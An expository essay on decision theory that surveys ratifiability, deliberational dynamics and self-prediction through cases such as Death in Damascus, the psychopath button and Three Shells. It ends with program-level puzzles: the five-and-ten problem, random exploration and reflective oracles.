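Gibbard and Harper (1978) adapted an old story, *Death in Damascus*, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. In their version, Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in, and he knows this when he chooses where to go.

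Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives Death a bias towards Damascus. If the man chooses Damascus, Death is there with probability 0.9, and if he chooses Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.6. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, so the values of U(B | A) are:

| Supposing he chooses | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 4 | 6 |
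| Damascus | 9 | 1 |

In each row the other city is better, so neither option is ratifiable. If a is the probability that he will choose Aleppo, then U(Aleppo) is 9 − 5a and U(Damascus) is 1 + 5a. CDT therefore favours Aleppo when a is below 0.8 and Damascus when a is above it. This is decision instability, in which leaning towards an option gives him evidence that the other one is better. EDT compares 4 for Aleppo with 1 for Damascus and recommends Aleppo.

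Andy Egan published a more lopsided case in 2007, which Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, took as the starting point for a new theory. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to be rid of them, but not at the cost of her own life, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press. Let pressing be worth 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −100 if she is, and let refraining be worth 0. Her credence, or degree of belief, that she is a psychopath is 0.05 now and 0.95 on the supposition that she presses. Then

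U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

U(press | press) = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

CDT, applied to her starting beliefs, recommends pressing. But if she supposes that she will press, refraining looks far better, so pressing is not ratifiable. Refraining is not ratifiable either. Her present credence of 0.05 is an average of her credences given each option, so her credence given that she refrains must be lower. Suppose it is 0.01. Then U(press | refrain) is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and pressing looks better.

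An agent who follows EDT compares −94.5 with 0 and refrains from pressing the button. Egan and Wedgwood consider refraining the only rational choice. Wedgwood allows that Death in Damascus may be a paradox in which no choice is rational, but he denies that the button case is one. If he is right, a rational choice does not have to be ratifiable.

### When two options pass, or only a bad one

Both acts are ratifiable in Skyrms's case of the Nice Demon, where the agent gets 1 for a correctly predicted first act and 2 for a correctly predicted second one. EDT recommends the second act, while CDT's recommendation depends on what she believes about the prediction. If s is her probability that the demon predicted the first act, CDT assigns that act an expected utility of s and the second an expected utility of 2(1 − s), so it recommends the first whenever s exceeds 2/3. Skyrms set s at 0.9, so an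 agent who follows CDT takes the first act and gets only 1.

Gallow objects to this dependence on prior opinion, using a similar case in which a fairy godmother has left cake wherever she predicted the agent would go. Applied to the demon, his argument is that the agent may rationally intend to do the second act, since deciding is up to her. Once she intends it, she expects the demon to have predicted it, and CDT endorses it. So she may form the intention and may then act on it, yet at the outset CDT forbids the second act. Trivial changes to her options can also reverse CDT's advice. Suppose she starts out thinking all her options equally likely. With two acts, s is 1/2 and CDT recommends the second. If there are three equally good ways of doing the first act, s becomes 3/4 and CDT recommends one of those.

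The theorem that Skyrms proved with this case limits how far deliberation can reconcile the two theories. It concerns models of deliberation that meet two conditions. The agent must be coherent, so that nobody can exploit the way her beliefs change by selling her bets that are sure to lose, and the probabilities of the states given each act must change continuously. No such model brings V and U together in the limit from every coherent starting point. (The theorem speaks of a limit because, once the agent is certain of one act, the others have probability zero and their V is undefined.)

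The proof assumes the agent is certain that the demon is right. If she thought the demon only 99% reliable, a process like Huttegger's, in which her act gradually stops being evidence, could still make the two theories agree. Skyrms allowed that a defender of such a reconciliation might say rational agents should not have priors like the one in his example.

Another of Skyrms's cases, Three Shells, shows that the ratifiability test can also give a bad result when exactly one option is ratifiable. The agent picks one of three shells after a perfect predictor has filled them. Shell F always holds $1. If the prediction was F, the other two shells are empty. If it was G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H, and if it was H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H. G is not ratifiable because an agent who picks it would have got a dollar more from H, and H is not ratifiable because she would have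 got a dollar more from G. Only F is ratifiable, so an agent who follows the test gets $1, although she would be certain to get $9 by picking either of the others.

### A veto or a preference?

Joyce distinguishes two rules against choices that an agent knows she will regret. The strong rule forbids any such choice, while the weak rule forbids it only if she has an alternative she would not regret. In the button case, the strong rule forbids both options and the weak rule permits both, so neither favors refraining over pressing it.

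The weak rule puts ratifiable options first but does not always forbid the others. *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014) discusses a "lexical" version of the requirement and reports that it also has a counterexample. Three Shells is a problem for any rule that puts ratifiable options ahead of all others, because such a rule leads the agent to the single dollar. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defection is ratifiable and cooperation is not, so both of Joyce's rules forbid cooperating.

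### Randomizing

William Harper pointed out that sometimes no option is ratifiable unless the agent can randomize. Suppose the man in *Death in Damascus* uses a device that sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.8, and Death can predict how he sets it but not the result. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Going to either city then has a value of 5, as does using the device, so using the device is ratifiable.

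Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proved that randomizing always yields a ratifiable act under two conditions. First, randomizing must not itself affect payoffs, so in every state the payoff of a mixture of acts is the corresponding average of their payoffs. Second, randomizing must not itself be evidence about the states. If the agent does A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, her beliefs about the states must be the same 80–20 average of her beliefs given A and given B. The proof resembles Nash's proof that games have equilibria. It maps each mixture to the options that would be best if the agent had chosen that mixture, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some mixture is among its own best options.

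Either condition can fail. If the device charges even a small fee, it is worth slightly less than 5 when each city is worth exactly 5, so no option is ratifiable. The second condition fails in Halpern's example of a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, she expects the agent not to choose, but always uses the red box if she expects the agent to randomize. Randomizing is then strong evidence that the money is in the red box, so choosing red outright would be better. But an agent who expects to choose red outright would do better to choose blue.

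The second condition is doubtful for the button too. If it held, an agent who presses with probability p would have credence 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p) that she is a psychopath, and the mixture would be ratifiable when p is about 0.086. But a willingness to take any chance of pressing might be a sign of psychopathy. Joyce makes the opposite assumption, that using a random device reveals nothing about the state. The agent's credence then stays at 0.05, and no mixture is ratifiable because pressing outright is worth more (4.5, against 2.25 for tossing a fair coin over it).

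Harper was content for causal theory to give no recommendation where no act is ratifiable, because he regarded such cases as "genuinely pathological". Halpern disagrees, since randomizing takes mental effort and so a penalty for it is quite ordinary. Skyrms advises an agent who sees that nothing is ratifiable to forget about ratifiability and choose the option with the highest current U, which in the button case means pressing.

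Randomizing doesn't help an agent that wants to cooperate with its copy. Whatever mixture of cooperating and defecting it supposes it will choose, and whatever that implies about the copy, it would do better by defecting, so defection remains the only ratifiable option.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Another answer is that the agent shouldn't act on CDT's first verdict. In a model from Skyrms, the agent calculates U for each act, becomes more confident that she will choose the act with the higher U, revises her beliefs about the states accordingly, and calculates U again. In one version, she updates the probability of each act by multiplying it by the act's U and dividing by the average U of all the acts, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce developed the model in different ways.

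Suppose the man in *Death in Damascus* starts with a = 0.5. Aleppo has a U of 6.5 and Damascus 3.5, for an average of 5, so a rises to 0.5 × 6.5 / 5 = 0.65. The next two steps bring it to about 0.72 and 0.75, and it continues towards 0.8, where both cities have a U of 5 and his beliefs stop changing.

In the button case, U(press) is 10 − 110c, where c is the agent's credence that she is a psychopath, so pressing and not pressing are equally good at c = 1/11. Below that, pressing looks better, so she becomes more inclined to press and c rises. Above it, the reverse happens. If her credence that she is a psychopath stays at 0.95 given that she presses and 0.01 given that she doesn't, she settles on a probability of about 0.086 that she will press.

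Joyce argues that this is what CDT requires. In his view, an agent can use CDT to evaluate her options at any moment, but she should act on the evaluation only if it reflects all her available evidence about what her acts would cause and is compatible with her being confident that she will do whatever has the highest U. The initial value of 4.5 for pressing meets neither condition. It leaves out her current preference for pressing, which is evidence that she is a psychopath, and it depends on her being about 96% sure that she won't press.

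It is less clear what she should do once her beliefs have settled. Both options now have a U of 0, so Joyce concludes that she may rationally pick either, as people do with identical tins of soup. This conflicts with Egan's intuition that pressing is irrational. If pressing is still strong evidence of psychopathy at the balance point, V(press) is still −94.5, and she can foresee that she will almost certainly die if she presses. Joyce could answer that an arbitrary pick between equally good options is no evidence about her character. That would make the pick harmless, but it gives up the stipulation that only a psychopath would press.

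The settled probabilities also depend on which of her beliefs stay fixed during deliberation. Joyce illustrates this with Egan's Murder Lesion, in which an agent considers shooting a king whose death would bring a golden age. Thirty per cent of people have a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands tremble, so that they would miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the others. Killing the king is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0, so shooting and refraining have equal expected value when the probability that she has the lesion is one half.

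If the agent holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, she ends with a probability of 0.6 that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, she ends with 0.4. Joyce associates the first approach with a view of free will on which the lesion doesn't constrain her choice, and the second with the view that the lesion partly causes her choice. He prefers the second but has no principled argument against the first.

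The problem is harder if somebody offers the man in *Death in Damascus* a fair coin to decide for him, for a price of 0.2, and Death can't predict how it will land. The coin gives him a 50% chance of survival wherever Death is, so it is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If he chooses for himself, his chance of survival is 40% in Aleppo and 10% in Damascus. Yet U(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) always add up to 10, so at every stage of deliberation at least one of them is 5 or more, and an agent who follows CDT never buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares use a counterexample of this sort, from Ahmed, against Joyce's version of CDT, and then defend FDT.

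An agent deliberating against an exact copy gradually becomes less confident that both will cooperate. If it starts out 90% confident, it is 84% confident after one step of the rule above, 48% after four and 5% after seven. Since both players will do the same thing, its expected payoff falls with each step, from 2.8 towards 1, even though each step moves the agent towards the option with the higher U.

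### Comparing options only within a state

Wedgwood proposes to replace both expected values. He takes his inspiration from Gandalf's remark in *The Lord of the Rings* that people can't choose the times they live in, only what to do with them. For Wedgwood, a decision depends only on how the options compare within each state, not on whether the agent is in a good state or a bad one.

In each state he sets a benchmark, which for two options is the average of their payoffs. An option's comparative value is its payoff minus the benchmark. The agent then averages this over the states, using their probabilities given the option, as EDT does. If the agent with the button is a psychopath, the benchmark is −50, so pressing has a comparative value of −50 and refraining +50. If she isn't, the benchmark is 5 and the comparative values are +5 and −5. This gives

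Pressing: 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25

Refraining: 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.45

and she refrains.

David James Barnett's "graded ratifiability" gives the same verdicts when there are two options. As Gallow describes it, the agent supposes that she has chosen an option and measures how much better or worse it is than the alternative. She does the same for the other option and picks the one with the higher score. Ordinary ratifiability depends only on whether a score is below zero, but this theory also counts the score's size. Pressing scores −94.5 and refraining −8.9, so she refrains. In *Death in Damascus*, Aleppo scores −2 and Damascus −8, so the man goes to Aleppo. In the Nice Demon case, the two acts score 1 and 2, so the agent chooses the second.

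These are also EDT's answers, but the theories disagree when the other player is a copy of the agent. If the copy matches the agent's choice with probability m, cooperating scores −(1 + m) and defecting scores 2 − m. Defection therefore leads by 3 for every value of m, whether the other player is an exact copy or a stranger who tosses a coin. EDT recommends cooperating because a copy's cooperation makes the agent's situation better overall, whereas Barnett's and Wedgwood's theories treat the copy's choice as part of the state and don't count how good the state is.

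Judging options only by how far each falls short of the other can leave an agent with less money, even when neither option is dominant. In one of Wedgwood's examples, a predictor who foresees the agent taking the left box puts $100 in it and $120 in the right box. If she foresees the agent taking the right box, she puts $500 in it and $1,000 in the left box. Wedgwood would take the left box because, if the predictor is correct, he gets only $20 less than the right box holds. He would then get $100, whereas taking the right box would get him $500 but fall $500 short of the left. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed with him.

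Both theories have trouble when the agent has more options. Wedgwood notes that an agent always has many dreadful options, such as giving all her money to a politician she despises, and that including them in the benchmark can change which sensible option is best. Two such options would be enough to make his theory favor cooperating with an exact copy. Suppose each is worth −1,000 whatever the copy does. The benchmark, which is the average of the four payoffs, is then −498 if the copy cooperates and −499.75 if it defects. Cooperating has a comparative value of 3 + 498 = 501, and defecting has one of 1 + 499.75 = 500.75. Wedgwood avoids such reversals by leaving out options that the agent is virtually certain not to choose, along with any that another option dominates. Defecting dominates cooperating, so cooperating is left out too and the agent defects.

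Barnett compares options in pairs, which can lead to circular preferences. Gallow gives an example with three boxes, P, Q and R, in which P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. He considers such preferences irrational. His own theory starts from the same pairwise scores but gives priority to the largest differences and drops any preference that would complete a circle. Here it drops the preference for R over P, which leaves P as the best box. The method comes from a voting system in which large majorities take precedence over small ones. In Three Shells, Gallow's theory picks G or H.

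Gallow's theory sometimes recommends a dominated option. In a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, the agent points to one of two boxes and gets its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose. The predictor is always right if she points with her left hand, but no better than chance if she points with her right, which costs a small fee. In every state, pointing to a given box with the left hand is better than pointing to it with the right, because it avoids the fee. Yet an agent who uses her left hand gets nothing, while one who uses her right has an even chance of $100. Gallow, like Spencer and Wells, recommends using the right hand.

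Even if dominance can fail here, it doesn't follow that an agent should cooperate with a copy. Gallow overrides a preference based on dominance only when it would form a cycle with stronger preferences. The twin prisoner's dilemma has only two options, too few for such a cycle, so he recommends defecting. Spencer and Wells also reject the dominance principle, but they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by another argument.

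### Indecision as an option

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz suggests that the original test works better if the options are states of mind rather than acts. An agent deliberating about a journey to Aleppo should consider what would happen if she *decided* to go, since she would also have to hire a horse and pack, and might never arrive. If the options are decisions, Schwarz thinks it natural to include states of indecision, in which the agent leans towards several acts to different degrees. These states behave like mixtures of acts, even if she has no coin or die to randomize with.

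In *Death in Damascus*, the man's only ratifiable option is then to remain undecided, leaning 80% towards Aleppo. In Three Shells, being evenly undecided between G and H is ratifiable and has an expected value of $9.50, compared with $1 for F. Schwarz's rule is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest value on the supposition that it is chosen. An agent who follows this rule stays undecided between G and H in Three Shells and chooses the second act in the Nice Demon case. Against a copy, the agent defects, because neither cooperating nor being undecided is ratifiable. Skyrms's gradual deliberation can end at a worse balance point, depending on where it starts, whereas Schwarz's rule picks the best one directly.

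Schwarz is not entirely convinced by his own proposal. Someone might punish indecision just as they might charge for randomizing, or an agent might dislike being undecided. It is also unclear how far the advice helps the man in Damascus, who will be in one city or the other tomorrow whether or not he has made up his mind.

### Does the button call for a new theory?

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against CDT: if Newcomb's problem does not refute CDT, the button doesn't either. The well-informed friend from Newcomb's problem gives this view some support. An agent who refrains from pressing is almost certainly not a psychopath, so a friend who knew that she wasn't one would have told her to press. A two-boxer who relies on such a friend's advice in Newcomb's problem needs to explain why she would ignore it here.

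MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explains the intuition against pressing by supposing that people are unsure which decision theory is right. Pressing gains 4.5 by CDT's initial calculation and loses 94.5 by EDT's. If an agent can weigh these stakes against each other, she should refrain once her credence in EDT exceeds 4.5/99, or about 4.5%. Refraining could then be sensible even for someone nearly convinced of CDT.

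MacAskill argues that taking this uncertainty into account strengthens the case for CDT. But an agent that does so would sometimes cooperate with an exact copy. EDT favours cooperation by 2, and CDT favours defection by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the copy cooperates. The agent should therefore cooperate if its credence in EDT exceeds (1 + q)/(3 + q). This threshold is one third if the agent is certain that the copy will defect, and one half if it is certain that the copy will cooperate.

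## Can an agent assign probabilities to the choice it is still making?

An agent that faces an exact copy knows that the two will choose alike, so its probability that the copy will cooperate is also its probability that it will cooperate. EDT and the ratifiability test both seem to require an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. EDT weighs each state K by P(K | A), which is normally calculated by dividing by P(A), the probability that the agent will do A. To test A for ratifiability, the agent supposes that it does A and uses the same conditional probability. CDT also requires P(A) when acts are evidence about states, because the agent's probability for a state is then an average over its possible acts, weighted by how likely it is to do each. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can or should have such probabilities.

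### The case against predicting one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that probabilities for acts play no role in a decision. A person picks the act she likes best, and how much she likes it depends on what she expects it to lead to, not on how likely she is to do it. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that every option must remain a serious possibility for the agent while she deliberates, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. The strong thesis is that she should have no probabilities for her individual options at all. Levi uses a bet to argue from the weak thesis to the strong one.

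Suppose a diner values red wine at 10 and white at 8, and somebody offers her a bet that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if she chooses red. Red with the bet is worth 10.01 to her, red without it 10, white without it 8, and white with it 7.01. She therefore takes the bet and chooses red, and she would do the same at any price below 1. If her probability for an event is the fair price of a bet that pays 1 when the event happens, she is certain that she will choose red. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option for her, so she has nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every decision, so the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

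Spohn also argued that the diner's willingness to bet on her own choice doesn't show how likely she thought she was to make it. Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays 5 if she chooses white. White with the bet is then worth 12, so she buys the bet and drinks white. She would do the same if the bet cost 46 and paid 50, although the odds are far worse, because only the gain matters to her and it is 4 in both cases.

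Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that this is a fault in using bets to measure beliefs. He is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he could win a million dollars by doing so, he would expect to lie awake worrying about it. A bet on one's own choice likewise changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Hájek also denies that certainty removes an option, since a diner who is certain that she will choose red wine can still choose white. She may also be sure that she will choose rationally before she knows which choice is rational, because she deliberates to find that out.

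Levi says that a deliberating agent's probabilities for her options are a "useless epiphenomenon", because she cannot use them to work out expected values without making the choice trivial. He doesn't say that she contradicts herself by having them, so the strong thesis is less drastic than the slogan suggests.

However, Hájek points out that a ban on probabilities for an agent's own choice extends to anything the agent believes to be correlated with that choice. If an agent is sure that its twin will choose as it does, it can't have a probability for the twin's choice without having the same one for its own. This is a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT. The man in *Death in Damascus* can't have a probability that Death is in Aleppo unless he has one for going there himself, and without the first probability he can't calculate U for either city. (Where one option dominates, CDT doesn't need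 the probability.) EDT doesn't need P(A) if conditional probabilities are basic, as Hájek prefers, rather than calculated by division. An agent can be 90% sure that its twin will match whatever it does, and so calculate V, without any view about what either of them will do. Skyrms's U(B | A) also needs only these conditional probabilities.

Levi thought the ban removes Newcomb's problem as a test case. He took the predictor's reliability to be the probability that someone takes one box *given that* the predictor has forecast it. EDT instead uses the probability of the forecast given the choice. Deriving that from Levi's figure requires a probability for the forecast, which then fixes a probability for the choice. The difficulty doesn't arise if the reliability is given as the shares of one-boxers and of two-boxers whom the predictor gets right.

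### Beliefs that make themselves true

A diner who changes her mind may go from being sure she will choose white wine to being sure she will choose red without learning anything new about the world. If beliefs should follow evidence, this looks irrational. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Becoming convinced that she will decide on red is part of how the diner decides on it, so the belief supplies its own evidence. As she finds more reasons to choose red, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and she has decided once she is certain. Joyce thinks that nobody can reach a deliberate decision without such beliefs. He agrees with his opponents that "I will probably do A" is never a reason to do A.

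Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of this dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the measurement of belief by bets in the 1920s, defined a degree of belief by the gambles a person would accept. Under that definition, she has no degree of belief about a choice she is now making. But the definition could be extended. A phone assistant might estimate its owner's choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings, and those estimates could be counted among his beliefs. Ramsey would have used the word "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief. Both could accept the principle Joyce calls evidential autonomy, that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

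That principle is harder to apply when there is a copy. Suppose a program has cooperated in eight of ten earlier rounds. It may set this record aside when it considers its own next choice, because that choice is up to it. But the record is also evidence about the copy's choice, which the program can't affect, so it doesn't have the same reason to ignore the record there. If it is sure that the two choices will match, it must assign the same probability to its own cooperation as to the copy's. It must therefore either treat the record as evidence about its own choice or ignore good evidence about the copy's.

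### Are Newcomb problems decisions at all?

Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb's problem is badly posed, because its description contains too much information. Suppose a forecast of one-boxing has probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. Suppose also that 90% of those with a one-box forecast take one box. The odds that she takes one box are then

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.99) = 1/11

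so her probability of one-boxing is 1/12 before she has begun to think. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed while the agent makes up her mind, and the probability of each act given each state changes as she leans one way or the other. If both sets of numbers are fixed, her choice has a fixed probability too.

Jeffrey thought that the influence of the hidden common cause stays fixed in a Newcomb problem. He imagined a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smokers with the gene continue to smoke with probability 0.9 and those without it with probability 0.5. In his view, she is already committed to one of these two gambles. She can't make it nearly certain that she will quit, so quitting isn't an option for her, and she can only find out which gamble she is in. Jeffrey said much the same about two prisoners who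 think alike. Each doesn't know what is moving her and mistakes this ignorance for indecision. He compared Newcomb problems to the staircase in an Escher print, where every step looks right but the whole is impossible. According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), Jeffrey still held this view in 2004.

Joyce again answers by appealing to self-fulfilling beliefs. The agent may start with a 1/12 probability of one-boxing, but if she decides to take one box, that decision is far better evidence about what she will do than any earlier statistic. She can therefore see herself as free to take either option, and Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

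Jeffrey's argument is weakest when the common cause is a shared program. He conceded that people making ordinary decisions may also be discovering how their minds are already made up. A deterministic program's choice is always determined in advance, even when it decides whether to carry an umbrella, so this can't be why its choice against a copy of itself doesn't count as a real decision.

Jeffrey's model of Newcomb's problem supports the same conclusion. The agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from one urn, which holds tickets marked "one box" and "two boxes" in an unknown proportion. As with copies that have an unknown rate of cooperation, her own draw gives her less evidence about the other draw as she becomes surer of the proportion, and two-boxing eventually has the higher V. However, if she knows that all the tickets are alike but not which kind they are, the correlation stays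 perfect and one-boxing has the higher V up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey found this "very hard to swallow as a real possibility", but it is the normal case for two machines that run the same deterministic program on the same input.

### What an agent that knows itself must expect

If agents can predict their own choices, knowing how they decide restricts what they can consistently predict. Skyrms proved one such restriction, which he called the ratifiability lemma. Suppose an agent will learn one of finitely many things, revise her beliefs accordingly and then choose an act with the highest U. She knows all this in advance, and she knows which act she would choose after each possible discovery, including how she would break any tie. Then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act.

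To see why, take any act A that she might choose and all the discoveries that would lead her to choose it. Since she knows which discoveries these are, supposing that she does A amounts to supposing that she has made one of them. After each of them, A has at least as high a U as any other option. If A leads B by 2 after one discovery and by 1 after another, then supposing she has made one or the other, it leads by between 1 and 2. So U(A | A) is at least U(B | A) for every B, and A is ratifiable. Any act that isn't ratifiable must have probability zero from the start. The discovery can come from thinking alone, and the lemma holds even if she learns nothing.

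In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable option, so an agent who knows that she follows CDT must give it probability 1 before she begins deliberating. If the predictor is perfect, she must also be certain that the opaque box is empty. She can't have the intermediate probabilities with which the problem usually starts. Skyrms concluded that for such agents, EDT and CDT recommend different acts in cases like the Nice Demon, where both acts are ratifiable, but no longer do so in Newcomb's problem.

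The same holds in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent must be sure that both players will defect. This isn't an argument for defecting, because the lemma assumes the agent maximises U. An agent that knew it followed EDT would be equally sure that both players would cooperate.

When no option is ratifiable, the lemma's assumptions contradict each other. Skyrms's example is the Mean Demon, who always predicts the agent's act correctly and punishes her for it.

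| | Forecast: act 1 | Forecast: act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Let x be her probability that she will do act 1. As the demon is always right, x is also her probability that he forecast act 1, so

U(act 1) = −50x

U(act 2) = −100(1 − x)

If x is above 2/3, act 2 has the higher U, and she knows she will therefore do act 2, so x should be 0. If x is below 2/3, act 1 has the higher U, so x should be 1. At exactly 2/3 the acts are tied, but she knows how she breaks ties, so x should again be 0 or 1. No value of x is consistent with what she knows about herself.

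If she doesn't know how she will break a tie, x = 2/3 becomes the only consistent value. If she maximises U without knowing that she does, any value is possible. So the contradiction comes from her self-knowledge, not from the way she chooses. It can also arise without a demon. Two copies would face the same payoffs if each lost 50 when both chose act 1 and 100 when both chose act 2, and a program that can read its own code may well know how it breaks ties.

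### Acts with zero probability

If an agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) is zero, P(K | A) is zero divided by zero, and V(A) is undefined. This is awkward for EDT because an agent that decides to cooperate with a copy does so by comparing the value of cooperating, 3, with the value of defecting, 1. Once it is certain that it will cooperate, the value of defecting is undefined, and it can't repeat the comparison that justified its choice. An agent that can foresee its choice from the start never has both values to compare.

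Taking conditional probabilities as basic allows P(K | A) to exist when P(A) is zero, but doesn't determine its value. Suppose an agent is certain that it and its copy will match, but only because it is certain that both will defect. The rules of probability allow it to think that if it cooperated, the copy would certainly cooperate too, but they also allow it to think that the copy would certainly still defect. Cooperation is worth 3 on the first view and 0 on the second.

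One could instead suppose that every act keeps some tiny probability, because an agent could always slip. V is then defined, but in van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the result depends on whether the two players' slips tend to coincide.

### A proof that makes itself true

A program that reasons about its own code can run into the same trouble even in a trivial choice. In the "five-and-ten" problem, the program may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own source code and to a full description of the situation, and it looks for proofs of statements of the form

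"If the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y."

If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the $10. This design seems safe, since $5 is less than $10.

Let S be the statement "If the program takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0." If S has a proof that the program can find, the program will find it and take the $5. The first half of S is then true because the program does get 5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if S is provable, S is true.

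The program's proof system can also reproduce this argument, since it has the source code. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So, given a long enough search, the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but it has given up $5 by relying on S, which is true only because the program acted on it.

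This is the logical counterpart of conditioning on an act with probability zero. Once the program is certain not to take the $10, "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets 10" are both true. A program playing against its copy could likewise defect because it had proved that if it cooperated, the copy would defect. The statement would be true because neither of them cooperates.

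### What random exploration fixes and distorts

A simple remedy is to have a random device override the program's decision, say, 1% of the time. The program then can't prove that it will leave the $10 alone. When the device makes it take the $10, it gets 10, so V for that act is defined and correct.

Against a copy, the remedy changes the problem. Suppose both programs normally cooperate, and that each has its own device that switches its act 1% of the time. Then

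V(cooperate) = 0.99 × 3 = 2.97

V(defect) = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

An agent that knows all this and compares the two values would do better by defecting. If both programs normally defect, cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting 1.04, so defecting is again better. The separate devices work like private accidents, which provide no evidence about the copy. If the programs instead draw from one shared source of random numbers, they always switch together, and cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1, whichever they normally do. EDT's advice therefore depends on whether the programs share a source of random numbers, however rarely they use random numbers.

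Exploration can also mislead an agent about a predictor. Suppose the predictor foresees what the agent decides, but not when the agent's random device will override that decision. An agent that normally takes both boxes will find the opaque box empty every time the device makes it take only one. It will conclude that one-boxers get nothing, although agents who decide to take one box find a million.

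Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, an agent that simply maximises expected value will avoid actions it believes are dangerous. It may then never learn that some of them are harmless. Much like the five-and-ten program, it keeps its mistaken belief because it never takes the action that would correct it.

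### Predictions that include the predictor

Exploration gives every act a positive probability, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent can predict itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that one can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if it decides without randomness and one has full information about it and its situation. For example, if a program does the opposite of whatever prediction it is shown, nobody can show it a correct definite prediction, and it can't make one for itself and then consult it. Agents that predict each other face a related problem, because each must predict an agent that is predicting it.

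Leike and colleagues deal with both problems using a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Each query specifies a program, an input and a number p, and the question is whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the probability is less than p and the program is certain to output 0 or 1. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

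A program can query an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way, because the program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random at that probability, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

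The same device lets the copies in the Mean Demon game assign consistent probabilities to their own acts. Suppose each copy asks the oracle whether its program does act 1 with probability greater than 2/3, then does act 2 if the answer is yes and act 1 if it is no. The oracle must answer yes with probability 1/3, independently for each copy, so each copy does act 1 with probability 2/3. Skyrms found the same value for an agent who doesn't know how she breaks ties, and here the oracle's random answers replace the unknown tie-breaking.

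Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, but no ordinary program can compute one. Leike and colleagues later showed that a program can approach one by producing better and better approximations, though it cannot determine how close it has come.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve a problem about learning. An agent can learn to predict others only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they actually do, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". This is hard to arrange when every agent chooses the best response to its own beliefs. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each is sure that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. The best response has the same form, so each agent's beliefs give some probability to the other's strategy. But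 if the agents also consider "tit for tat", the strategy of copying the other player's last move, the best response can be a strategy that neither had considered. Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set.

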